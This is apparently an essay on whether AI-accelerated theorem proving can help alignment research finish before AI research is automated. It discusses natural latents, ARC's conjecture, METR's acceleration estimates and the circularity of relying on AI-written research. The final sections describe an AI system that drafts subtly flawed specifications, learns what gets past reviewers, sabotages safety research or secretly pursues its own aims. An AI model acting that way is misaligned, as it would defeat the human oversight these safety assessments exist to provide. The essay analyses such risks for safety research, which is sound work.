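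In real data the conditions hold only approximately, so the theory measures the errors in bits. Call the notebooks X and Y. The mediation error, written I(X;Y|Λ), is the information that X and Y still share once someone knows Λ. There are two ways to measure redundancy:

- The *stochastic* errors, I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X), measure how much each notebook adds about Λ for someone who has already read the other.
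- The *deterministic* errors, H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y), measure how uncertain someone still is about Λ after reading one notebook.

Adding a private coin flip to Λ shows the difference. Neither notebook reveals anything about this coin, so the stochastic errors stay at 0 while the deterministic errors rise to 1 bit each. The stochastic definition therefore lets irrelevant information into the concept. In a note published with *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier paper of theirs mediocre, mainly because this definition had weakened its guarantees. But the stochastic conditions are easier to test for in data.

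They therefore wanted to show that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. In April 2025 they offered $500 for an answer. The statement, in the form that Lorell later used, is that there is some number C such that for any X and Y with finitely many values, and any Λ, one can find a Λ′ for which

I(X;Y|Λ′) + H(Λ′|X) + H(Λ′|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)].

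Finding the best possible value of C is still an open problem. A prover could work on it, but people have been revising the definitions and the form of the theorem, so a large part of the work is still choosing what to state.

### Problems nobody can write down

When the task is to invent a definition, it is hard to say what would count as an answer. Suppose a program has to take one of two envelopes, containing £5 and £10, and decides by working out what would happen if it took each one. The program is fixed code running on a fixed input, so which envelope it takes is a mathematical fact. If it takes the £10, then "the program takes the £5" is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5, and the program has been reasoning from an impossible supposition. Agent theorists call this a *counterlogical*.

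The obvious definition of what would happen if a supposition were true, namely whatever one can prove from it, fails because anything follows from a contradiction. One can prove that taking the £5 would bring a million pounds, and also that it would bring nothing. The open problem is to find a rule that takes a false mathematical statement and returns what would have been the case if it had been true. Unlike ARC's conjecture, the statement of this problem contains a phrase, "would have been the case", that no one knows how to define. A commenter on the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argues that since counterlogicals do not exist, even listing the properties they should have requires philosophical progress. The same commenter thinks many problems in agent theory are either ill-defined like this one or too hard, because programs are so varied that it is difficult to prove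 much about them in general.

"Goal" is similarly hard to define. Suppose we say that a system has a goal if its behaviour gets the highest possible score under some scoring rule. A stone in a road then has a goal, since a rule could award it a point for lying still. Requiring the rule to be simple does not help, because this one is simple. Requiring the system to reach the same result from many starting points excludes the stone but still includes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. None of these definitions explains how the marble differs from a person looking for a job.

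The agent theorist Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has been away from the field for a couple of years, doubts in the same discussion that anyone can direct mathematicians to the important parts of the problem. In his experience, people do not keep a large question open for years while making cumulative progress on it. He roughly estimates that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to a solution, though he says he may be deluded. An earlier attempt somewhat supports his pessimism. Another participant recalls that around 2012–2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of agent theory began, tried to turn parts of alignment into problems that would attract mathematicians, and that it later mostly gave up hope of finishing its technical agenda in time.

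AI makes it much easier to write lists of problems. The mathematician Lionel Levine has published a collection called Math for AI Safety, which grew out of a survey article. While he was writing it, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research areas. Nobody yet knows how many of these problems would be worth solving, and Levine calls the collection very much a work in progress.

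### What AI has done for agent theorists

In August 2025, before AI was much help with such problems, Wentworth and Lorell believed they had settled their question by hand. They published a proof with C = 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), and they expected almost all of their future work to build on it. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then studied the proof to learn the technique and improve the number. They write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. One step replaced the latent with a modified copy and assumed that this could only multiply the errors by a small factor, but they found cases where the factor had no limit.

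Harwood and Gillen tried to repair the proof and failed, although their numerical searches suggested that the theorem was true. The worst ratio they could find between the best deterministic and the best stochastic latent was about 1.82. One of their ideas was to show that the stochastic errors always add up to at least a fixed fraction of the smallest of three quantities: the information X and Y share, the uncertainty about X given Y, and the uncertainty about Y given X. A reader pointed out a counterexample, similar to the two notebooks, in which all three quantities equal 10 bits but the errors are exactly 0. Harwood and Gillen suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

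In March 2026 someone asked on LessWrong how much theorists were using AI for agent foundations. The fullest answer is evidently Wentworth's, since it describes working with "David" (Lorell). Lorell tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. The models were best at finding known facts relevant to the problem, and could occasionally combine a few into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that did not make sense together. According to an update written after Claude Fable came out, Claude had dramatically sped up their coding but was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. A question about Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol got the reply, apparently from Lorell, that it was too early to tell.

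On 11 August Lorell announced a proof of the theorem with C = 1,771. He had spent about a month trying different ways of working with leading AI models, mainly having them formalize and prove statements in Lean. He did not write the proof out in prose, and he hoped for a simpler one that people could follow. When a reader asked whether the difficulty was a sign of missing theory or of an unnatural conjecture, he said he had no idea.

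There is good reason to believe the result. Another researcher had formalized the same conjecture by hand before the announcement, and a little extra code was enough to derive that version from Lorell's proof. Because a person had written the statement and a kernel had checked the proof, nobody had to trust the AI systems in between. However, a reader who had spent about three weeks on the problem with Fable gave up after the model had found and fixed flaws in its argument dozens of times, because he could no longer tell how much of it was real.

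Within weeks, contributors using AI had brought C down to 698 and then to 96. A Lean proof also showed that C is at least 1.948, so Harwood and Gillen's searches had missed the worst cases. One contributor extended the theorem from two variables to any number, with GPT-5.6 doing most of the work. He had read the formal statement and was happy with it, but then noticed that it required the latent to be recoverable from all the variables except one, when he had meant that any single variable should be enough. He then proved the intended version too.

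The size of C determines whether the theorem is useful in practice. Suppose the stochastic errors for a pair of notebooks add up to 0.01 bits. With C = 1,771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent whose errors total at most 17.7 bits. That guarantee is useless, because a latent that carries no information has an error of only about 10 bits, the information the notebooks share. With C = 96, the bound is 0.96 bits. If C turned out to be 2, it would be 0.02 bits.

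### Kaarel's objection

Yudhister Kumar argues that mathematical AI gives safety research an opening. A commenter named Kaarel replied sharply that the central bottleneck is the philosophical understanding needed to turn a scientific or philosophical problem into a mathematical one. He thinks that for almost all such problems, getting to a well-defined mathematical question is most of the way to a solution. He also believes that economists and physicists have very few precise mathematical problems whose solutions would excite them, and that there are basically no well-defined problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. He added that turning a single pivotal problem into tractable mathematics would be enough.

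A commenter from the research group ACS also thought the bottleneck came before formalization, in moving from concepts to mathematics, and favoured having people and AI do philosophy together. Another commenter pointed out that AI could become superhuman at settling well-specified problems without being able to come up with good mathematical concepts. This gap would be hard to notice, and would show up mainly in problems that AI failed to solve and people later solved. This commenter thought alignment needed better conceptual insight more than proof-based guarantees.

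Kumar agreed about conceptual insight, but argued that proofs that are easy to produce help people get it, because they can find out far more quickly what a candidate definition implies. He said that game theorists, for example, could work out the equilibria of much more general games, and moral philosophers could test the consequences of their theories. He accepted that such results are harder to interpret outside mathematics, and that some questions are too far from a formal statement to be worth attempting yet. But he thought others, such as how to break a neural network down into circuits, were close enough.

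The natural latents theorem fits Kaarel's claim fairly well. The problem was precise, and in 2025 its proposers called the result foundational, but a year later a contributor who had used a great many tokens on it wrote that he did not think it particularly important for the wider research agenda. The theorem is useful because it lets theorists use the cleaner definition with less worry, but nobody has yet used it to make an AI system safer. ARC's conjecture is a better candidate for an exception, because refuting it could change what a whole organisation works on. However, changing the direction of a group of five researchers would matter far less than solving the kind of pivotal problem Kaarel has in mind.

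The same theorem is a good example of Kumar's claim. Lorell's version adds the errors together, so a small redundancy error can offset a larger mediation error. The contributor wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error is no larger than the stochastic latent's and its redundancy errors grow by at most a constant factor. Another reader then posted a comment from Claude Opus 5 showing that this version is false.

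In numbers, the counterexample goes like this. X is a fair coin flip, and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. They share 0.531 bits of information. Let the stochastic latent show X on 1% of occasions, chosen at random, and otherwise show nothing. This reduces the information that X and Y still share by 1%, to 0.526 bits, at a redundancy error of only 0.0047 bits. A deterministic latent cannot do something 1% of the time:

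- If it always says nothing, X and Y still share the full 0.531 bits, which is over the limit.
- If it says anything, the cheapest choice is to report X, and someone who sees only Y is uncertain about that by 0.469 bits.

The redundancy error has to grow by a factor of 100. If the stochastic latent shows X only 0.1% of the time, the factor is 1,000. The factor keeps growing as X becomes rarer, so no constant is large enough.

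Anyone can check the counterexample with a calculator, without trusting Claude. The contributor accepted it and moved to a weaker version. The mathematician Daniel Litt, interviewed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, gives finding counterexamples to inequalities as a kind of problem that suits the tools available to models. Claude also explained that the failure depends on the limit being exact, so this counterexample stops working if one allows a little slack. Claude could not settle which version the contributor should want. He preferred the one he was pursuing because it seemed cleaner.

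The history of ARC's conjecture shows what a prover could and couldn't add. The first version was about circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence to explain was a circuit that always outputs 1. ARC dropped this version after two objections. First, under some natural ways of drawing a random circuit, most circuits give the same output for every input, so always outputting 1 is no surprise. Second, if circuits are drawn in a way that avoids this problem, the checking program can just try some inputs. If a typical random circuit outputs 0 half the time, 20 random inputs will all give 1 in only about one case in a million, so the program needs no hint.

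An AI prover would probably have discovered both objections quickly. It would have proved the conjecture false for some kinds of random circuit and true for others. Neither result would have been about explanations, and ARC's researchers would have seen this from the proofs, but only someone who knew what the conjecture was for could have recognised the problem. ARC next tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. An all-zero output is so rare that searching for one by trying inputs is hopeless, but random circuits of this kind still do not behave like random functions. ARC then moved to the reversible circuits. It says it would revise the conjecture again if somebody found a clever checking program that works by sampling, and looking for one is a good job for AI.

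A prover could speed up very little of the work of defining "goal". A person can think of the stone counterexample in a minute, and of the marble in perhaps another. Theorists already refute such definitions faster than they can propose good ones, and they lack the next candidate. Kumar is therefore right about problems like natural latents, where it took sixteen months to learn whether a natural-looking statement was true, but Kaarel is right about the concepts that alignment most needs, however fast checking becomes.

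The remaining hope is that AI will propose the concepts. One mathematician described pasting an unfinished paper into Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and asking how the research could be extended. Usually the ideas he got were enthusiastic but useless. This time the model described the far-reaching vision that had led him to write the paper, which appeared nowhere in the text and which he thought none of his graduate students had seen as clearly. So even an old model could sometimes work out the purpose of a piece of mathematics. But he had already had the idea himself, and this was one success among many failures. Wentworth and Lorell, who used much stronger models and asked them daily, reported no comparable case of a model proposing a new concept.

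## Whether the speed-up would come early enough

A theory-heavy alignment programme has to finish before developers build the systems it is meant to make safe. Yudhister Kumar's argument that this is now possible depends on a window in which AI speeds up mathematics more than it speeds up AI research. Even if he is right that one will open, it may be too short. The window's length depends mainly on how soon AI companies can automate their own research. How much theory people can finish in that time depends on how much of it consists of proofs.

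### Why mathematics might come first

ARC's Jacob Hilton had already argued that a gap of this kind was plausible. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an AI system that could formally prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, any mathematical statement that a human mathematician could have settled in ten years. Hilton considered such a system a serious possibility within four to eight years, and thought it might exist for several years while AI was still worse than people at most office jobs.

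Hilton's main reason is that mathematics is easy to check. Where a computer can easily judge results, as in board games, fairly little research effort has been enough to produce superhuman AI. It is harder to judge whether an AI system is running a small business well. Developers would have to collect feedback from long, expensive tasks in the real world, and Hilton thought this could delay automation of such work by two to five years or more.

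But this is a gap between mathematics and the wider economy, and Kumar needs one between mathematics and AI research. Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. A commenter replied that this omission might explain much of the gap, because automating research engineering alone could make AI progress about three times faster. Hilton expected AI's ability in easily checked programming to stay close to its ability in mathematics. Much of AI research is easily checked programming, since anyone can measure whether a new program trains a model faster. The ability that would speed up mathematics would therefore also help to speed up AI research, which would shorten the window Kumar needs.

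### Public records in optimisation

In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, looked for signs that discovery had sped up since January. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though the evidence was weak. METR found no clear acceleration in seven series of optimisation records, where people compete to make programs or methods more efficient. This looks like the pattern Kumar predicts, with mathematics ahead of the engineering that makes AI models better.

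Two of the seven series concern the training of neural networks:

- **nanoGPT** is a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Competitors have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019. AI gets the credit for five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the gain.
- **CIFAR-10** is a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. An AI system holds the acknowledged record, having cut the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not outstanding by the contest's past standards.

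The other five have little to do with AI development. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change of pace. Gurobi, a commercial solver for planning and scheduling problems, became only 0.6% faster in its 2025 release, compared with 13.1% the year before. The remaining three track file compression, a public library of optimisation problems, and a theoretical bound on the number of operations needed to multiply matrices.

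This is weak evidence for a long window. AI agents collected the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain. Companies also have good commercial reasons to keep discoveries secret, so METR thinks they may well be finding efficiencies that are not public. Some do become public. For example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process that made its models generate text over 15% more efficiently.

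The series also fit poorly with Hilton's explanation. A faster program is about as easy to check as a proof, so if only ease of checking mattered, optimisation should have sped up along with mathematics. METR calls the result something of a puzzle and suggests that people may have spent much more on using AI in some fields than in others. If that is the reason, the gap could close as soon as companies decide to spend the money.

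### What happens inside the companies

Companies' own figures point to much faster change. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that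 by September, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work.

None of this shows how much faster the whole company is moving. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but that it was less sure of this than before because its tests had become too easy for its models.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main conclusion, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement,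 in which AI systems design their own successors.) METR's best single measure puts the speed-up at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it.

The doubling is best treated as a rough estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR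 found most informative. But some of METR's other findings suggest that companies' public figures are too low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

Given METR's findings, the flat optimisation records are better evidence about public contests than about AI companies. AI research is speeding up in the same months as mathematics. Mathematics may still be speeding up more, as Kumar claims, but nobody has measured the two on a common scale. The best evidence for a remaining gap is that people still matter a great deal to AI research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development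 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### When the window might close

Kumar expects near-superhuman mathematical AI by the end of March 2027. Several dates for the automation of AI research give an idea of how long the window would then last:

- **9 months.** Benjamin Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, thinks near-full automation there is plausible by the end of 2027, thezvi reports.
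- **12 months.** OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.
- **15 to 21 months.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had medians of June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher when Kumar wrote in May 2026.

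These dates refer to different events, and a company's target is not a forecast. Todd's date extrapolates from a very short trend. Still, informed people have recently underestimated the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and according to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

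The start of the window is uncertain too. OpenAI's October model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it tried, so near-superhuman mathematics by March looks optimistic. Theorists don't have to wait for it, because today's provers are already useful to them. But they have to finish before the window closes, because developers will still need time to build, test and adopt an alignment method after someone proves its key theorem.

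A slowdown in frontier AI development would give theory-heavy alignment programmes more time. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, The Indian Express reports. So far the effect is hard to see, since Amodei made his call in the same weeks that METR was finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic proposal for a system that would let companies in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so.

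If such a system returned companies to their earlier pace, progress that now takes one year would take two. Hilton warned that a coordinated slowdown could also delay mathematical AI. But theorists would still have existing provers, so a slowdown starting today should help them, unless it also restricted their access to those provers.

### How much theory fits

Suppose a programme needs 20 years of work at human pace, and AI makes proof work 50 times faster. If proof work is 40% of the total, it shrinks from 8 years to about 2 months, but the programme still takes about 12 years because the rest of the work is no faster. If proof work is 90% of the total, it shrinks from 18 years to about 4 months, and with the remaining 2 years of work the programme takes about 2.4 years.

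In a third case, proof work is again 40% of the programme, but faster proofs also triple the speed of everything else, because theorists learn sooner which ideas are wrong. The other work then takes 4 years instead of 12, and the whole programme takes about 4.2 years.

| Share of proof work | Speed of other work | Time to finish | Finished after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | unchanged | about 12 years | 16% |
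| 90% | unchanged | about 2.4 years | 85% |
| 40% | three times faster | about 4.2 years | 48% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the share of proof work in a real programme, but they show why better provers soon stop helping much. In the first case, making the prover another ten times faster would save less than two months. To finish within two years with the other work at human speed, about 92% of the programme would have to be proof work. If the share were 40%, the other work would have to go about 6.5 times faster to meet the same deadline.

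Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it in its own work. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but human review of the code had become the bottleneck. In October, users of its best internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive. METR considered these quick polls very weak evidence and estimated that the company as a whole was going only about twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even an earlier estimate of 4 times is very unlikely to be literally true, since AI would have to be worth as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking.

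Verifying software with a clear requirement is probably close to the second row of the table. Agent theory is closer to the first row, and may be worse, because so much of the work is finding the right definitions. Whether it can reach the third row depends on how much of the time in agent theory is spent waiting to find out whether a conjecture is true. A good prover could have saved Wentworth and Lorell most of the sixteen months they waited for an answer about natural latents, but it would hardly help someone trying to define "goal".

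The calculation also assumes that theorists will keep working the same way. When a task becomes much easier, people often find new uses for it. A commenter on Hilton's post expects that if stating a problem formally became almost the same as solving it, some industries would test prototypes mathematically instead of building them. Theorists could likewise write down five versions of a conjecture, have all five settled overnight and choose the most useful. They might also prefer long, ugly arguments that need little insight and that no one would have attempted by hand. Both changes would raise the share of proof work. But someone has to understand the results, and reading thousands of lines of machine-written proof could slow the rest of the work.

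How much a slowdown helps depends on the same shares. An extra year is enough to complete about 8% of the programme in the first row and about 42% of the programme in the second. A pause would therefore do most for the programmes that AI already helps most, unless it lasted long enough for people to do the conceptual work themselves.

### Theory that also makes AI more capable

Theory could also speed up the development of the AI systems it needs to stay ahead of. Kumar expects it to help safety more than capabilities, since only safety methods have to work the first time. The history of deep learning supports him, as theory has contributed very little to the field over twenty years. The exception usually cited is muP, a mathematical rule for scaling up a network so that settings tuned on a small version also work on a large one.

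However, that history comes from a period when theory was slow and expensive, and trial and error was the better investment. If theory becomes cheap, developers may start to use it. A reply to Kumar names two theories that safety researchers like and that could lead to more capable models. Singular learning theory studies how the geometry of a network's possible parameters affects what the network learns, so a complete version of the theory might suggest faster training methods. Computational mechanics describes what a system has to keep track of to predict a sequence. If it showed that a model lacked some operation, developers could build a model that had it.

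Mathematics done by AI has already produced a small gain of this kind. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications. METR notes that this cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The method didn't have to work the first time, because engineers could measure its effect.

Using AI to prove theorems about safety also differs from making AI better at proving theorems. Theorists who only use existing models add little to anyone's capabilities beyond the results they publish. Building better mathematical AI has wider effects. Hilton sees a significant possibility that mathematical skill transfers to other abilities, though he expects the transfer to weaken as models become more specialised. He thinks it matters more that such work leads to general discoveries about machine learning. But he also expects mathematical AI to favour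 defence, for example through formal verification, and AI companies will pursue it whatever safety researchers do. Overall he considers building it only mildly preferable to other work on capabilities.

ARIA moved money from training models to building verification tools because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills soon. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says the tools will be open source so that frontier companies can use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. A model in training would have to write code with a proof that a trusted kernel accepts, which is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. Dalrymple calls this a win-win because better provers would make ARIA's tools more valuable.

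The same training could also make models better at programming, which is the part of AI research that companies have automated most. ARIA probably makes little difference to this, because companies already train models on formal proofs and are looking for harder tasks. But it can influence which tasks the models practise on, and building a firewall that resists every attack is a better task than most.

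Companies can also restrict what their models help with. According to METR, Anthropic says it limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with building large training systems. A company could do this and still let its model help prove theorems. Such limits would slow outsiders who want to build competing models, but not Anthropic's own researchers.

The most serious worry is about the work that proofs don't speed up. To get from the first row of the table to the third, theorists could use AI that reasons better about vague questions whose answers can't be checked. But AI research needs the same ability, for example to choose which experiments to run, so the improvement could speed up that research too. An improvement aimed only at philosophy might avoid this, but it might turn out to help with other work as well. Asking a model to think step by step began as a simple prompting trick, and it helped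 lead to the reasoning models that companies now use for almost everything.

Suppose better conceptual reasoning triples the speed of both theorists' other work and AI development. The programme now needs 4.2 years, but the two-year window shrinks to eight months, so theorists finish 16% of the programme, the same share as without the improvement. If AI development becomes only 1.5 times as fast, the window lasts sixteen months and they finish about 32%. Theorists gain only if the improvement helps them more than it helps developers. There is some reason to expect this, because developers also need computing power for their experiments, and better reasoning can't replace all of it. But METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next year.

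## Whether the plan hands the hard problems to AI systems

The plan to finish alignment theory with AI help makes sense only if people can use research from AI systems they have no particular reason to trust. If they had systems they could trust with anything, they would already have solved most of the problem the theory is meant to address. How much trust they need depends on which parts of the research they give to the AI.

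### Four degrees of reliance

People can rely on AI systems to four degrees, from least to most:

1. **Proof search.** People write the statement, the AI looks for a proof, and a kernel checks whatever it finds. A bad proof wastes computing time but does no other harm.
2. **Drafting.** The AI proposes specifications, world models or definitions, and people decide which to accept. A mistake gets through if the reviewers miss it.
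3. **Judgement.** The AI decides what a result implies for safety, for example whether a theorem about idealised agents applies to a particular neural network. People may read its reasons, but they act on its conclusion.
4. **Hand-off.** People no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the quality or safety of the research. This is how the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), defines the term.

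Hand-off is not inevitable even if AI systems become very capable researchers. Carlsmith points out that people could let such systems work at full speed, evaluate the results as they arrive, and step in only when they see a problem.

Guaranteed safe AI can make a lot of progress using AI systems for proof search and drafting. For a firewall, engineers can write the rule themselves, and the AI only has to prove that the program follows it. A power grid needs a larger world model, which an AI system could draft and engineers could compare with measurements. An assistant that advises millions of people would need a model covering every route to serious harm, and nobody could read all of it. People would have to rely on an AI system's judgement that the model left out nothing important.

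ARC can use AI to search for proofs of its conjectures and to draft revisions to them. But no proof checker can certify the explanations its finished method would depend on. Until ARC has a theory of when an explanation is good enough, it would have to rely on an AI system's judgement.

Agent theory requires the most from AI systems. David Lorell's theorem about natural latents needed only proof search, because people had already written the statement. But an AI system would have to draft the definitions that the field lacks. If people could not follow the concepts in a theorem about ideal agents, an AI system would also have to decide whether the theorem holds for the systems that companies build.

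### The circularity charge

Critics say the plan is circular. People want an AI system's help with the hard parts of alignment because they don't know how to align one, but they could trust it with that work only if it were already aligned. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, which answers the objection for proofs.

A critic in an early forum discussion of their paper showed a limit of this reply. Suppose people want a guarantee that nobody can fly a certain plane into a building. One AI system writes this as a formal specification. Another writes the plane's software, along with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof. The system that writes the software can be hostile, because nobody will run the software unless the proof passes. But nothing comparable checks the system that writes the specification.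 If it defines "building" to exclude buildings under construction, the proof can pass and the plane can still hit one. The critic concluded that the whole safety problem remained, now in the choice of specification. The problem would be worse if the specification were a mass of mathematics as hard to read as a neural network.

Omohundro answered that people should write the rules, and that the early ones would mostly be digital versions of rules they already have, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. This avoids the circularity, because AI would only search for proofs. But the guarantee would then cover only harms that people can already describe precisely, and ARC and the agent theorists are mostly worried about other harms.

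The reply doesn't extend to specifications because people judge a specification partly by where it came from. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. In his example, an investigator believes a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent so much detail. That inference would fail if the suspect were superintelligent. Whether a kernel accepts a proof depends only on the proof, but a person reviewing a specification also relies on expectations about what mistakes its author would make. Someone who would catch a colleague's honest mistake may miss an error in a draft from a system that has learned what gets past reviewers.

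Proof search can still take over part of the review. Suppose an AI system drafts a definition of "goal". A second system could look for absurd consequences, such as a proof that a stone lying in a road has a goal. The kernel checks the proof, and the reviewer only has to decide whether the consequence is absurd. Nobody needs to trust either system, and developers could reward the second one for every absurdity it finds. If it finds none, that doesn't show the definition is good, because the search may have been poor. The method also works only when people can recognise an absurd consequence, which is easy when the definition is applied to a stone but may be hard when it is applied to an unfamiliar kind of mind.

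### Research that people can evaluate

Carlsmith thinks the circle is easier to escape than it looks. He is aiming for an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, not for an aligned superintelligence. Such a system should be easier to build safely, and could then help with the rest. He thinks the main obstacle, apart from deliberate deception, is telling good research from bad, and he divides research by how people do that:

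- **Number-go-up** research has a precise score, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. People only have to see whether the score improved.
- **Normal science** has no single score, but people can test ideas by experiment or check them by formal methods. Biology and physics belong here.
- **Conceptual research** has neither. People think about it and argue, and they have to reach a view without finding out the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

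Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because it has strong, well-established methods of checking. Even without proof assistants, people have a fairly good record of judging whether a piece of mathematics is correct. His categories depend on how people evaluate the work, not on how much insight it took. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research, because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

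Theory-heavy alignment programmes involve both proofs and conceptual questions. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include attempts to formalise agency and work by Christiano and others on defending models against backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. Mathematicians can check the theorems in this work, but proving more theorems about a formal definition of agency may not show whether it captures what people mean by the word.

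Carlsmith proposes to automate the research that people can evaluate and use it to get better at evaluating the rest. He mainly means experiments on AI models, and regards formal methods as less central. Once AI systems could do such experiments as well as top researchers, they could run many tests of how people judge work they don't fully understand. For example, experimenters could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them by working with the model. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance enable people to find them.

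Carlsmith also answers the circularity charge. People can build an AI system that does physics without doing much physics themselves, and the same may be true of conceptual alignment research. But he is only cautiously optimistic. Deciding whether such a system is safe would itself be partly a conceptual project, because someone would have to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk. He also doubts that methods for helping people judge difficult work will always be enough. A large team of ordinary crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and AI systems debated the answer.

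Supporters of theory would start from proofs instead of experiments. This would give them a more reliable check, but they would lose some of what Carlsmith wants from experiments, because a thousand checked theorems provide no evidence about how well people judge definitions. Theorists could collect that evidence separately by keeping a record of their failures. ARC dropped two versions of its conjecture about coincidences in random circuits after finding flaws. If it had kept one private, it could have asked outside mathematicians to review it with AI help and counted how many found the flaw. Agent theorists regularly discard definitions and could do the same.

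The essay *Automation collapse* raises a difficulty for the experimental route. If an AI system invents a new method of training safe models, and people accept it because the resulting models do well in tests, they still need an argument that the tests would have exposed an unsafe model. They would need the same argument if a person had invented the method, so the AI system has saved them only the work of inventing it. They could instead check the AI system's reasoning about why the method works, but that may be hard.

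An AI system can prove a theorem, but someone still has to argue that the theorem implies safety in the real world. If people make that argument, the plan does not hand the hardest problem to AI, but that step goes no faster than people can work. If an AI system makes the argument, people are relying on its judgement. Programmes with little time left will find it hard to resist having AI make the argument, because that is faster.

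### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people research the safety of the next. At each step the research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. They argue that this estimate could look convincing and be badly wrong even if the AI systems don't deliberately sabotage the research, though sabotage would make the problem worse.

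The plan depends on tasks that people are bad at judging. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a mathematical result does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define one. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, and every safety assessment contains at least two of them.

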